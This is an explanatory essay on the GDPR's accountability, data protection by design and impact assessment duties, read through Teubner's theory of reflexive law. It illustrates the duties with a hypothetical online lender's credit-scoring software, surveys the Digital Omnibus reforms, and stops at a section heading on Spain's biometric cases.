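# Accountability, data protection by design and impact assessments in the GDPR as reflexive law

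## Reflexive law and the GDPR's turn to self-assessment

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's general law on personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. The EU adopted it in April 2016, and it has applied since 25 May 2018. It binds public bodies and companies of every size, but not people who handle data for purely personal or household purposes.

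Most of the GDPR's duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how personal data are processed. For example, a hospital is the controller of its patient records, and a shop is the controller of its customer list. The people the data are about are called data subjects, and they have rights against the controller. Every member state has a supervisory authority, a public regulator that can investigate controllers, fine them and order them to stop processing data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings these national regulators together.

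Much of the GDPR leaves controllers to work out what they must do. They judge the risks of their own data use, choose the safeguards and must be able to prove what they did. Legal scholars have several names for this way of regulating. The oldest related idea is "reflexive law", which a German law professor proposed in 1983.

### From notification to self-assessment

Europe's earlier data protection laws relied more on notifying the regulator or asking its permission. Yeung and Bygrave (2021) point out in *Demystifying the modernized European data protection regime* that some of the first national laws had extensive licensing requirements. The GDPR's direct predecessor, the 1995 Data Protection Directive, had a lighter system. Controllers notified the regulator of most of their processing, and the regulator examined risky processing before it began, a step known as "prior checking" (Rijo,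 2026, *DPIA*).

The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, compiled the notifications into a public register that listed the purposes of the processing, the groups of people concerned, the kinds of data and the recipients. Binns (2015) used copies of this register in the doctoral thesis *Openness for Privacy* to survey what British organisations did with personal data. The register was therefore informative, but a controller could file an accurate description of its processing without ever asking whether the processing was a good idea.

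The drafters of the GDPR also had doubts about notification. Binns quotes a recital (an explanatory paragraph in the preamble) of the draft, under which impact assessments and other procedures aimed at processing "likely to present specific risks" would replace notification. The notification duties ended in May 2018. Controllers now have to comply with the data protection principles and be able to demonstrate it (Article 5(2)), build safeguards into their systems (Article 25) and assess high-risk processing in writing before they start (Article 35). They generally do not need advance permission. The burden of proof has also shifted to the controller from the regulator, which previously had to show non-compliance.

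### Three kinds of law

Gunther Teubner wrote *Substantive and Reflexive Elements in Modern Law* in 1983, when faith in the regulatory state was low and the political argument had narrowed to a choice between more regulation and deregulation. He thought there was another possibility, which he described by adding a third type, reflexive law, to the sociologist Max Weber's distinction between formal and substantive law.

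A dispute about pay shows how formal, substantive and reflexive law differ. Suppose an employee has agreed to work for very little and now objects. Under formal law, a court asks only whether the agreement is valid. If it is, the wage stands, whatever its effect on the employee's life. Under substantive law, the legislature cares about the result, so it sets a minimum wage and the court raises the pay to that level. Under reflexive law, the legislature gives workers the right to organise, obliges the employer to bargain with them and sets rules for the bargaining so that the two sides meet on roughly equal terms. They may then agree on any wage. Teubner used contracts in general to make this comparison, and he already saw some reflexive potential in collective bargaining.

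Defenders of formal law justify it by individual autonomy, since the state marks out areas in which people can arrange their affairs as they please. Substantive law grew up with the welfare state, and its defenders justify it by the failures of the market. Reflexive law has elements of both. Its supporters agree with welfare-state lawyers that the state should intervene, and they do not take the existing distribution of power as given, but they do not want the state to take full responsibility for the outcome. Teubner called the aim "regulated autonomy".

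### Why substantive law fails, and what to regulate instead

Teubner's case against substantive law draws on two German social theorists, Niklas Luhmann and Jürgen Habermas. Luhmann described modern society as a set of specialised systems, such as the economy, science, politics, education and law, each with its own way of reasoning and its own internal complexity. To steer one of these systems by command, lawmakers would need a model detailed enough to predict how it will respond. Teubner argued that no legal system, or any other single system, can build such models.

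Habermas argued that people may accept the prices and wages set by the market because they see them as nobody's decision. Once the state takes charge of these results, it needs public loyalty for every one of them, and governments cannot create that loyalty at will.

Teubner expected that if lawmakers pressed on regardless, their rules would either have no effect, because people in the regulated field would go on as before, or work but destroy the patterns of life they were meant to improve. He pointed to schools and welfare services, where critics had complained for years that legal programmes followed criteria foreign to teaching and care.

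According to Ubilla (2024), in *Legal Forms and Reflexive Legal Forms*, Luhmann held that law cannot serve as a tool of social engineering at all, and that politicians threaten the legal system itself when they use law this way. Teubner kept most of Luhmann's theory but rejected that conclusion, because he believed indirect steering could still work.

Indirect steering means that lawmakers regulate organisation, procedure and competence: who takes part in a decision, what steps they must follow and who has the right to decide. Lawmakers leave the content of the decision open. In Teubner's phrase, the role of law is to "decide about decisions".

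His remarks on private organisations come closest to data protection. He thought courts and regulators were reaching the limits of what they could control from outside. Lawmakers could instead prescribe internal structures that force an organisation to deal with outside conflicts in its own decision-making. His main goal was to make organisations alert to the harm they do to others while pursuing their own ends, rather than to equalise power or widen participation. Effective internal control would then replace outside intervention. A company that must weigh the risks to its customers before it uses their data in a new way is in much the same position.

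Discussing consumer protection, which he admitted was a "shaky example", Teubner wrote that the strategy necessarily fails where inequalities of power and information persist despite attempts to even them out. This matters for the GDPR because data subjects usually know far less than controllers about what happens to their data. Teubner also presented the whole theory as a hypothesis with speculative foundations that still needed strong empirical testing.

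### Blankenburg's objection and Teubner's reply

The first serious attack on Teubner's theory came within a year, in the same journal. In *The Poverty of Evolutionism*, the empirical sociologist Erhard Blankenburg (1984) objected that Teubner had presented a policy preference as a stage in the evolution of law. His main complaint was that, historically, procedural rules had added to substantive rules rather than replacing them, and had usually helped lawmakers regulate areas of life that had previously had no legal rules.

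In the mechanism he described, a legislature enters a new field without knowing what rules would suit it, so it prescribes a procedure and leaves the substance for later. Supervisory agencies and participatory bodies then write detailed rules of their own. The procedure also gives people something to contest in court, and the judgments become precedent. The field ends up with more substantive law than before, though the legislature wrote little of it.

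Blankenburg went through Teubner's examples. He noted that collective bargaining began with workers rather than lawmakers. Workers forced employers to negotiate through strikes and boycotts, often illegally, and the procedural law came afterwards as an attempt to control the conflict. British unions boycotted the procedures of the Industrial Relations Act in the early 1970s until the government had to withdraw it. In Germany, the labour courts dealt largely with people who had already lost their jobs, and mostly awarded money, so they did little directly to prevent unjust dismissals. They did have an indirect effect, because larger firms wrote more detailed internal rules to stay out of court.

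He was blunter about the "conscience" of organisations. Firms and schools under pressure can set up advisory boards, but these may only absorb protest. Their effect depends on who sits on them and what powers they have. He suspected that many reflexive rules would lead people to find new ways of avoiding the law.

Teubner's (1984) rejoinder, *Autopoiesis in Law and Society*, recast the theory of reflexive law in terms borrowed from biology. An autopoietic system produces its own elements out of its own elements. Legal decisions refer to legal rules, which rest on legal decisions, and an economy or a school system is closed in a comparable way. Lawmakers therefore cannot change the parts of such a system directly. On this account, the usual picture of legislation, in which a goal leads to a rule, the rule changes behaviour and the changed behaviour achieves the goal, is wrong. Outsiders can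 only stimulate a system to regulate itself, and they cannot control how it responds.

Two of Teubner's replies directly concern Blankenburg's evidence. He agreed that procedural law has existed for centuries, but said he meant only procedures that lawmakers design with the other system's self-regulation in mind. He also denied promising less law. He expected legalisation to continue and claimed only that its quality might change.

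That answer deals with the objection but makes the theory harder to test. If the theory allows for ever more rules, counting rules cannot refute it, and Teubner offered no measure of "quality" to use instead. The answer also does not refute Blankenburg's mechanism, which seems likely to operate under the GDPR. Yeung and Bygrave observe that the regulation's principles give controllers little guidance in advance, so much depends on how the authorities fill them in. A growing body of official guidance would be what Blankenburg predicted, but it would show that the GDPR's duties are unreflexive only if it left controllers with no decisions of their own to make.

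Later versions of the theory are harder still to apply. By 1993, Ubilla reports, Teubner used the term "reflexive law" only where the legal system recognises itself as one autopoietic system among others and accepts the consequences. It seems hard to check an article of a statute against that criterion. The 1983 version, which emphasises organisation, procedure and competence, is more usable.

### Three labels for neighbouring ideas

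Scholars of the GDPR mostly use other terms. One is meta-regulation, the state's regulation of how firms regulate themselves, which comes from the study of regulators and companies. Binns takes it from the regulatory scholar Christine Parker, who defines it very broadly as any regulation that regulates another form of regulation, but is mainly interested in how law controls self-regulation inside corporations. She adds a condition, the "triple loop" of evaluation, which requires firms to gather and disclose enough information for regulators and affected groups to judge how well the self-regulation works. Without it, a company could write its own rules without being accountable to anyone.

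Meta-regulation and reflexive law overlap, but neither contains the other. Teubner's idea of reflexive law extends well beyond companies, to unions, schools and even the way judges apply a standard such as good faith. Meta-regulation is compatible with a good deal of substantive law. A legislature can set the result it wants and let the firm choose the means, and the regulator can punish the firm for missing that result. Teubner would have lawmakers refrain from setting the result.

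In collaborative governance, public authorities and private parties share the work of setting, applying and checking standards. A regulator and a trade association that draft a code of conduct together are practising it, even if no member company changes how it makes decisions. But a legislature that sets the rules for wage bargaining and then leaves the bargaining to employers and unions has made reflexive law with very little collaboration.

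Scholars label the GDPR's approach differently. Binns (2017), in *Data protection impact assessments*, calls its impact assessment regime meta-regulation. He had considered "co-regulation" in his thesis but found it too loose, since writers apply it to anything from industry codes with statutory backing to trust marks. Yeung and Bygrave see a hybrid of command-and-control (binding rules with penalties), design-based regulation and meta-regulation. Margot Kaminski and Gianclaudio Malgieri, in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR*, speak of collaborative governance, which they set beside individual rights. Bronstein (2022) also speaks of collaborative governance and contrasts the GDPR with South Africa's data protection statute. The legislature there copied the command-and-control features but left out impact assessments and certification.

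Binns, at least, gives no support for tracing these writers' ideas back to Teubner. The bibliography of his thesis does not list Teubner, and he builds on Parker's theory. The word "collaborative" is not evidence of Teubner's influence either. The labels are connected by a similarity between ideas, which can be examined without establishing who read whom.

### Testing a duty

To tell whether a legal duty is reflexive, one can start by asking who sets the standard. If the legislature or the regulator has already decided what the organisation must do, the duty is substantive, even if it involves a lot of paperwork. A reflexive duty prescribes how the organisation must reach its decision but leaves the content of that decision largely to the organisation. Blankenburg's mechanism suggests that a duty's classification can change as guidance and court rulings accumulate.

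Teubner kept a role for the state in overseeing self-regulation. He described arrangements in which public authorities watch the bodies to which they have delegated a task, and change the structure when it fails to produce accountability. Parker would have the people affected take part in this oversight too. An organisation that alone sets its standard and judges whether it has met it is merely regulating itself.

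The hardest thing to establish is whether the organisation learns from the process. A firm may complete and document every step without changing its plans. Evidence of learning would be a project that the firm altered, delayed or dropped because of what it found, or a change in how it approached the next one. The old notification system falls short on this measure because a British controller could keep an accurate entry on the register for years without reconsidering what it did with the data.

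## How the three duties work, step by step

Article 5(2) requires controllers, in a single sentence, to comply with the data protection principles and be able to prove that they do. The principles, listed in Article 5(1), are broad. Controllers must process data lawfully, fairly and openly, and only for purposes they have specified. They must collect only the data they need for those purposes, keep it accurate and secure, and delete it when those purposes no longer require it.

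A hypothetical online lender uses software that scores every applicant and refuses anyone below a cut-off, without an employee looking at the application. A refused applicant complains to the supervisory authority that the lender counted a debt she paid off years ago. The lender then has to show how it checks its data, using records, test results, contracts with its data suppliers or other evidence, and the authority does not have to prove that the data are unreliable. If the lender has no evidence to show, it is in breach of Article 5(2) even if its data are correct.

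The burden is the same in court. After hackers stole data on millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency, one of them sued for compensation. In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the agency had to prove its security measures were appropriate, but that the theft did not in itself show they were inadequate.

Outsiders often cannot prove anything about a system they cannot access. Bygrave (2017), in *Data Protection by Design and by Default*, discusses *I v Finland*, a 2008 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights. A woman with HIV suspected that people had read her records at a public hospital without permission. The hospital had no full log of who opened patient files, so she had no evidence. Finnish law would have let her claim compensation for a leak, but the judges found that this did not protect her private life and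 that she had needed practical protection to keep unauthorised readers out.

### Article 25: safeguards by design

Article 25(1) applies the same approach to all personal data. Controllers must build appropriate technical and organisational measures into their processing, both when they decide how to process the data and during the processing itself. The article's example is pseudonymisation, which means replacing names and other identifiers with codes and keeping the key separately. Organisational measures include rules on which employees may open which files.

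The appropriate measures depend on the state of the art, the cost, the circumstances of the processing and the risk. The EDPB explained these factors in its Guidelines 4/2019, which it finalised in October 2020.

Controllers have to keep up with the state of the art as it changes. If researchers show that they can reverse the lender's method of pseudonymisation, the lender cannot defend the method by saying it was good practice five years ago.

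Cost includes staff time as well as money. The lender may pick the cheaper of two equally effective measures, but lack of money does not excuse it from adopting a safeguard it needs. According to Bygrave, the Commission and the Council wanted to let controllers take cost into account, but the Parliament's draft did not allow it.

The circumstances are the "nature, scope, context and purposes" of the processing: how the controller handles the data, how many people this affects and how often, the controller's relationship with them, and what it wants the data for. A lender whose customers urgently need money has more to consider than a shop that sends a newsletter.

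Risk means the likelihood and severity of harm to people's rights and freedoms. It excludes the lender's own risks, such as lawsuits and bad publicity. Bygrave notes that an impact assessment will settle many of these factors, but Article 25 also applies to low-risk processing, which requires no impact assessment.

### Article 25: safeguards by default

Under Article 25(2), controllers must, by default, process only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. The rule covers how much data they collect, what they do with the data, how long they keep them and who can see them. Personal data must not become accessible to an indefinite number of people unless the individual acts to allow it. For example, a social network may not make new profiles public automatically.

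This means the lender's application form should ask only for what the credit decision needs. The lender may not copy the contact list from an applicant's phone in case it is useful later, or let its marketing staff browse the files of people it has refused.

Bygrave reads the default rule in Article 25(2) as stricter than the design rule in Article 25(1). The design rule is largely about process and is qualified by the list of factors, while the default rule requires a result, apparently without qualification. The default rule therefore resembles what Teubner called substantive law. But the lender, as controller, chooses the purpose, which determines what data are necessary, so it keeps some influence over a standard that looks fixed.

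### Bygrave's criticism

Nine months before the GDPR applied, Bygrave wrote that Article 25 was ambitious but would have limited effect on how engineers build systems. Its language is vague and complex, and he compared its legalese to "a form of encryption" for engineers without legal training. He also found little authoritative guidance on how to comply with the article. He expected regulators to have trouble imposing stiff penalties for breaches of such general duties, although they have since fined companies under Article 25.

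The other incentives seemed weak to him. A regulator setting a fine must consider the safeguards a controller had in place, and a controller with good safeguards may not have to tell people about a data breach. These rewards are indirect, and a controller benefits from them only after something has gone wrong.

Bygrave had two further objections, both about the market. Article 25 binds controllers, but other companies often make the basic design decisions. If the lender buys its scoring software, the vendor may have decided how the software stores data long before the lender became a controller. The preamble to the GDPR only encourages such producers to take data protection into account. Lawmakers seem to have hoped that controllers would demand better products, but he doubted that controllers had enough buying power. Many businesses and governments also do not want strong privacy protection.

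The EDPB's guidelines address part of this. They explain the factors and give examples for each principle. The test is effectiveness, so a controller should be able to show that a measure works, for instance by tracking complaints or error rates. The guidelines do not prescribe specific measures, so an engineer still has to translate the principles into a design. Guidance also cannot extend Article 25 to software vendors or give companies a commercial reason to care. Even Bygrave saw value in the article as a way to start a conversation between regulators and engineers, though this is a modest role for a binding rule.

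### When an impact assessment is compulsory

Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing that is likely to put people's rights and freedoms at high risk. Article 35(3) names three cases in which controllers always need one:

- systematic and extensive evaluation of people by automated means, leading to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects
- large-scale processing of sensitive data, such as health data, or of data on criminal convictions
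- large-scale, systematic monitoring of a publicly accessible area

The lender falls under the first of these. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision that significantly affects someone.

For less obvious cases, Europe's regulators drew up nine criteria in 2017, which the EDPB repeats in its *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026). As a rule of thumb, processing that meets two criteria usually needs a DPIA, though one can be enough. If the processing meets two but the controller considers the risk low, the controller should record its reasons.

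| Criterion | Does the lender meet it? |
|---|---|
| Evaluation or scoring | Yes |
| Automated decisions with legal or similar effects | Yes |
| Systematic monitoring | No, unless it tracks customers' accounts |
| Sensitive or highly personal data | Possibly, because it holds financial records |
| Large-scale processing | Yes, if it has many applicants |
| Matching or combining datasets | Yes, if it adds credit agency data to its forms |
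| Vulnerable people | Some applicants may be |
| Innovative technology | Depends on the scoring method |
| Processing that keeps people from a service or contract | Yes |

### What goes into the assessment

Article 35(7) sets out the minimum contents of a DPIA. The lender must describe the processing and its purposes, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to applicants, and state the measures it will take against those risks. If a simpler score using half the data predicted repayment equally well, the lender would struggle to show that processing the other half was necessary.

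If the lender has a data protection officer, an independent adviser whom some controllers must appoint, it must ask for that person's advice. It does not have to follow the advice, but the EDPB asks in its template what the lender did in response. The lender must also seek the views of data subjects or their representatives, such as a debt charity, "where appropriate". That phrase gives the lender a good deal of discretion, and Article 35(9) also protects its commercial interests. In the same template, the EDPB asks controllers who consulted nobody to explain why.

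Controllers can rate risks by any method they like. According to the EDPB's *Explainer* (2026) to the template, they usually score likelihood and severity on scales of two to five levels and multiply the scores. Suppose the lender uses four levels for each and treats a result of 9 or more as high risk, 5 to 8 as medium and 4 or less as low. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Risk to applicants | Rating with the safeguards first planned | Added safeguards | Residual risk |
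|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong debt record leads to a refusal | 3 × 3 = 9, high | Applicants can check and correct the record before the decision | 2 × 3 = 6, medium |
| The score disadvantages an ethnic group because it uses postcodes | 3 × 4 = 12, high | The lender removes postcodes and compares refusal rates between districts | 2 × 4 = 8, medium |
| Hackers steal application files | 2 × 4 = 8, medium | The lender encrypts the files and deletes refused applications sooner | 1 × 4 = 4, low |

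The starting rating, which the EDPB calls the inherent risk, already accounts for the safeguards in the lender's original plan. The residual risk is what remains after the lender adds further safeguards.

Multiplying likelihood by severity can mislead. The EDPB warns that a risk may be unacceptable if the harm would be very severe, however unlikely the lender thinks it is. The lender therefore cannot dismiss the theft of its files just because the score is 4.

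The EDPB also wants controllers to look for harm that occurs when everything works as planned. The lender's score can disadvantage people from certain postcodes even if nobody hacks the lender or makes a mistake. A company that treated the DPIA as a security check would find the third risk in the table but could easily miss the second.

### When the lender must consult the regulator

Suppose the lender removes postcodes and tests the score again, but the gap between districts hardly narrows because other data, such as applicants' shopping habits, reveal much the same information. The likelihood stays at 3 and the residual risk at 12. The lender can drop those data too, have employees review refusals or abandon the project. If it wants to go ahead while the residual risk is still high, it must first consult the supervisory authority under Article 36.

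Article 36(1) requires consultation where the DPIA indicates a high risk "in the absence of measures taken by the controller to mitigate ...", which could be read to cover almost every DPIA. Regulators take it to mean the risk that remains after mitigation, and the EDPB's template follows that reading.

If the authority thinks the project would break the GDPR, it has eight weeks to give written advice and can take another six if the case is complex. It can pause the deadline while it waits for information. It may also use its other powers, including the power to impose a ban. The authority can still intervene after the deadline, so a lack of response does not mean approval.

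The lender itself chooses the scale, assigns the scores and decides how much risk it can accept, so if it scores its risks leniently, it may never have to consult the authority. The authority can demand to see the DPIA and disagree with it, but by then the lender may have been refusing applicants for years.

The lender must also review the assessment where necessary, and at least when the risk changes. The risk could change because the lender buys a new source of data, or because an economic downturn changes who falls behind on loans.

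### What a DPIA cannot change

The lender has considerable freedom to choose its methods and safeguards and to decide whether to launch the product. But a DPIA cannot make unlawful processing lawful. The lender needs one of the legal grounds in Article 6, such as consent or the need to perform a contract, even if every risk in its table is low. If it wants to use health data to predict who will repay, it also needs an exception under Article 9, and encrypting the data does not remove this requirement. It must also respect applicants' rights to see and correct their data and Article 22's limits on fully automated decisions.

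The maximum fines also differ. Breaches of Articles 25, 35 and 36 carry fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of the principles in Article 5, including accountability, the limits are €20 million or 4%. If the lender had a turnover of €1 billion, it could be fined up to €20 million for failing to carry out a DPIA and up to €40 million for violating the principles. The lender therefore has good reason to do its paperwork properly, but complete paperwork does not protect it if the processing itself is unlawful.

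### Towards a standard form

National authorities have published their own guides and templates for DPIAs, and the Irish law firm Matheson calls this variety a core reason for a common European template. The EDPB adopted one on 10 March 2026, invited comments until 9 June and planned to finalise it afterwards. National authorities would then adopt it either as their only template or as a "meta-template" with which national forms must be compatible.

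In *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026), the EDPB said that controllers did not have to use the template and could choose their own method of analysis. The template standardises what they write down. Controllers who use it record whether each safeguard is planned, partly implemented or implemented. Under the explainer, a measure counts as "implemented" only if it works in practice and there is evidence for it. At the end, the controller must decide whether to reject the project, consult the authority, approve the project or approve it on conditions.

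CEDPO, a confederation of data protection organisations, said in its response that a DPIA works best when product and security teams can use it to reduce risks, and warned against seeing it mainly as a legal reporting instrument. It asked the EDPB to separate the core questions from extra ones for complex or risky projects. The concern is reasonable because a long form, though it may make a small company more thorough, may also lead it to treat the assessment as a matter of filling in boxes.

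On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other EU digital laws. At present, each national authority must publish a list of processing that requires a DPIA, and may publish a list of processing that does not. The Omnibus would replace these with EU-wide lists and make the list of exempt processing compulsory. It would also introduce a common template and method for carrying out DPIAs.

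Under the Commission's plan, the EDPB would prepare the lists, template and method, and the Commission would review and adopt them. In a compromise draft of May 2026, the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member states, instead had the EDPB establish and publish them. The Commission could still adopt the template in a legal act. The draft provided for a review at least every three years.

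A common method would affect the lender more than a common form would. If the method fixed the risk scale and the threshold for high risk, the lender could no longer avoid consultation by choosing a convenient threshold. It would also have less reason to think about what harm means for its own applicants. The May draft presents the method as a way to make compliance easier, so it is unclear how far a controller could depart from it.

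The same draft addressed part of Bygrave's complaint about Article 25. Processors, companies that handle data on a controller's behalf, would be expected to apply data protection by design to the services they offer. The controller would remain responsible for deciding why and how to use the data. A vendor that only sells software to the lender and never handles applicants' data would not be a processor, so the change would not cover it.

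### Where the Digital Omnibus stands

In February 2026 the EDPB and the EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, welcomed the proposal's aim of greater harmonisation but urged lawmakers to reject a narrower definition of personal data (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). Many member states complained that the Commission had produced no impact assessment for the proposal, according to a Council of the EU note of 1 June. They were especially concerned about the changes to the GDPR, which could affect fundamental rights.

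Member states' ambassadors failed to reach agreement on 7 October. On 21 October they approved a negotiating mandate for the Digital Omnibus (ST 14756/2026), as Rijo reported in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the mandate keeps the GDPR's existing definition of personal data. Before the vote, negotiators had added a requirement that the Commission report on whether the GDPR's obligations are proportionate for small companies.

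The European Parliament had not adopted a position by 25 October. Its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and the privacy group noyb said 248 of the amendments from the centre-right European People's Party would weaken privacy. In March, national leaders called for a deal by the end of 2026, but the Council and the Parliament cannot begin negotiating until the Parliament has agreed its text.

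## The GDPR as collaborative governance, and how well it works

Privacy impact assessments date from the 1980s and were at first voluntary. Earlier writers had mostly classed them as self-regulation, command-and-control or some form of co-regulation. Binns preferred to call the GDPR's compulsory version meta-regulation. The online lender illustrates why, since it chooses its own safeguards but must carry out the assessment. He then drew on regulatory theory to assess the regime's prospects.

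### Conditions for meta-regulation

In his thesis, Binns had already used Parker's idea of the "open corporation", a company that lets outsiders examine and influence how it regulates itself, to analyse impact assessments. The GDPR goes about halfway towards the disclosure that Parker's "triple loop" requires, because regulators can demand to see a DPIA but applicants and debt charities have no general right to read it. Yeung and Bygrave note that controllers do not have to publish their DPIAs, although regulators encourage them to.

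Yeung and Bygrave add two conditions from Julia Black's work on financial regulation in Britain. A company's interests must match the regulator's goals, and the company must be competent to run its own controls. Black argued that the 2008 financial crisis showed how badly these assumptions can fail, leaving regulation "myth-based".

The lender's interests only partly match the regulator's. The lender loses money when borrowers default, so it wants a score that predicts repayment well on average. But if it wrongly refuses a reliable applicant, it loses only a little interest, while she may lose the chance to repair the car she drives to work. The DPIA has to make the lender take such refusals seriously anyway.

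It is also uncertain whether companies can assess risks competently. Environmental impact assessments, which are similar to DPIAs but older, informed decisions by public agencies, whereas under the GDPR the company assesses its own project. Yeung and Bygrave think this could gain companies' support and build a culture that takes risk seriously. They also see a real danger of box-ticking, partly because many organisations will not understand what assessing risks to "rights and freedoms" means.

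### Kaminski's reasons for regulating algorithms

Kaminski's *Binary Governance* (2019) addressed companies' use of algorithms to decide who got credit or a job, which American law left largely unregulated. Scholars disagreed about whether to respond with individual rights or with oversight of whole systems. Kaminski thought this was partly because they had different reasons for wanting regulation, which she called instrumental, dignitary and justificatory.

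Instrumental reasons concern consequences such as error, bias and discrimination. If the lender's software refuses too many people from one ethnic group, regulation should correct that. Kaminski considers these reasons dominant in the debate. They usually lead to systemic remedies, such as technical requirements that a system must meet before use, audits and oversight boards.

Dignitary reasons apply even when the software gets the answer right. One is that letting a machine decide about a human being treats that person as an object, a view *Binary Governance* describes as largely European. Another is that the software judges people by the categories they fall into, so it may refuse a careful borrower because people with similar shopping habits tend to default. A third is that profiling threatens autonomy, because it narrows the choices people see, and people who do not know how or why a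 company is targeting them are easier to manipulate. Kaminski attributes much of the anger over Cambridge Analytica, the firm that targeted American voters before the 2016 election, to this worry.

Justificatory reasons concern whether the decision is legitimate and are close to the idea of the rule of law. A human decision-maker can take account of something the rules left out, as when a police officer learns that a speeding driver is on the way to hospital. Software may have no way to identify such a fact as relevant. The grounds it does use may also be questionable. If the lender finds that people who apply at night repay less often, the correlation may be accurate, but it is a poor reason to give someone who works night shifts.

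Kaminski argues that no single approach can serve all of these purposes. An audit may reduce the lender's error rate without giving any refused applicant a hearing. An applicant who uses her rights may get a false debt record corrected, but she cannot tell from her own file that the software refuses twice as many people in her district. Kaminski therefore proposes "binary governance", which combines individual due process rights with collaborative governance of the whole system. She reads the GDPR as an example, and expects its two halves to sometimes support each other and sometimes conflict.

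Much of Kaminski's case for individual rights depends on accepting the dignitary and justificatory reasons. Someone who cares only about error and bias could accept everything she writes about systems and still ask why individuals need rights if the audits are good. She answers this with a separate argument about who takes part in the GDPR's collaborative governance.

### The collaborative half of the GDPR

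Kaminski counts impact assessments, codes of conduct, certification and regulatory guidance among the GDPR's collaborative tools. A trade association can draft a code of conduct for its members and submit it to a supervisory authority for approval. A company can ask an accredited body to certify that its processing meets approved criteria. Regulators publish guidance on the GDPR's vaguer terms, often after inviting comments on a draft.

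According to Kaminski's *Binary Governance*, collaborative governance at its best draws on what companies know, wins their support and changes how they make decisions internally, while public authorities keep it directed at the public interest. Changing how companies make decisions is close to what Teubner wanted from reflexive law. But Kaminski gives public authorities a larger continuing role than he did, and she wants good results as well as good procedure.

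It is hard to say how much rule-making power these tools transfer. Yeung and Bygrave point out that the legal status of an approved code is uncertain. If the lender's trade association has a code on credit scoring, breaching the code may or may not also breach the GDPR.

### The missing third party

Kaminski's main criticism is that the collaboration takes place mostly between regulators and companies. In her view, an impact assessment should be a "tripartite conversation" that includes the people affected or civil society groups, but under the GDPR companies use it mainly internally and at most discuss it with the regulator. She thinks this threatens the quality and legitimacy of the rules, and suggests that the weakness of civil society in the EU may be part of the cause. She expects collaborative governance of algorithms to fail without some accountability to the public and to stakeholders.

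Kaminski and Malgieri (2025), in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, describe an arrangement in Seattle that gives outsiders a much larger role. When a city department wants to buy surveillance technology, a community working group writes an assessment of its effects on privacy and civil liberties. At least five of the group's seven members must represent organisations that serve or protect communities with a history of disproportionate surveillance. Under the GDPR, the equivalent would be debt charities writing the assessment of the lender's software. But community boards that oversee American police technology are generally advisory and short of money, and Kaminski and Malgieri raise the possibility that participation is only for show.

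By 2025 Kaminski's view of the GDPR had become somewhat more favourable. She and Malgieri count it among the newer laws that give third parties a role in accountability, and they call the duty to seek data subjects' views significant "on paper". They still find the duty weak in practice, because official guidelines suggest that a simple survey could be enough, many companies never have to do a DPIA, and regulators do not review every DPIA. They want groups to have a right to contest AI systems after launch that can affect how a system works or whether it stays in use. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR*, they had also proposed that controllers use DPIAs to produce layered explanations.

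### Individual rights as a form of oversight

Because outsiders have so little part in the collaborative process, Kaminski argues that individual rights also serve as a way for them to check controllers. Data subjects can ask a controller for their data and for information about automated decisions. If several hundred applicants refused by a lender do this and pass the replies to a charity or a newspaper, it may be able to work out how the lender's system treats people in general. Bad publicity, lost customers or an investigation could follow. The GDPR may therefore need individual rights, in her view, even if the only aim is to reduce error and bias.

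She admits that the work would be slow and expensive and would need a lot of coordination. Freedom of information laws might make some impact assessments public, but these laws apply mainly to public bodies and would not normally cover the lender.

Gillis and Simons (2019), in *Explanation < Justification*, are more sceptical of relying on individuals. They define an institution as accountable when it must justify its choices to someone with meaningful powers of oversight and enforcement. A loan applicant who learns why a lender refused her has no such power, and the details of her case will not show how the whole system works. Gillis and Simons argue that companies should justify their systems, including the commercial aims behind them, to regulators with the necessary information, resources and powers, and not only to individuals.

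Kaminski would probably agree about the regulators, since she also wants systemic oversight. Judging from her other work, she would likely reply that a regulator with enough power may still not know where to look. In *The Case for Data Privacy Rights (Or 'Please, a Little Optimism')*, Kaminski (2022) argues that individual rights are necessary but insufficient, and that centralised governance without them will run into predictable problems that these rights could help to solve. The two positions conflict mainly over where to direct limited effort.

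### 177 decisions on data protection by design

Enforcement gives some evidence of whether companies can comply only superficially without consequences. Dewitte (2024), in *The Many Shades of Impact Assessments*, reviewed 177 administrative and judicial decisions on data protection by design, issued by 26 supervisory authorities in 24 countries up to the end of 2023. For each decision, he looked at the measures the authority expected, how it treated risk and when the controller should have acted. He published the decisions and his coding so that other researchers can check his work.

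When he grouped the decisions by the measures at issue, the largest group involved a missing or inadequate risk assessment. Ireland's regulator found that Facebook's Irish company had not properly considered the risks to children whose contact details became public when they switched to an Instagram business account. Poland's regulator reprimanded a waste company that had printed a list of addresses where people were in quarantine with COVID-19. The company had left human error out of its risk assessment.

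Many other decisions criticised poor documentation. After twelve data breaches at Meta, the Irish regulator held that internal wiki pages giving only a high-level overview of the security measures did not by themselves prove compliance. Belgium's regulator applied the accountability rules to a private individual whose cameras partly faced the neighbours, and required a register of the recording.

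Dewitte concludes that Article 25 works as a proxy for a fundamental rights assessment. That would extend the logic of the DPIA well beyond the cases where Article 35 requires one. In his examples, regulators examined what the controllers had considered and rejected documents that contained too little information, which is evidence against the fear that regulators will accept any completed form. They also sometimes set the remedy themselves, requiring anything from small adjustments to a complete overhaul of the processing. Blankenburg expected procedural duties to acquire substance in this way.

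The review cannot show how often controllers assess risk badly, because regulators mostly write decisions about cases in which someone has complained or something has gone wrong. Dewitte also reads Article 25 together with the accountability duties and Article 35, so his findings do not isolate the effect of Article 25. The 177 decisions come to only about seven per country in five and a half years. He may have missed some, but on these figures a controller with a poor risk assessment had little reason to expect a decision against it.

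### Spain's biometric cases

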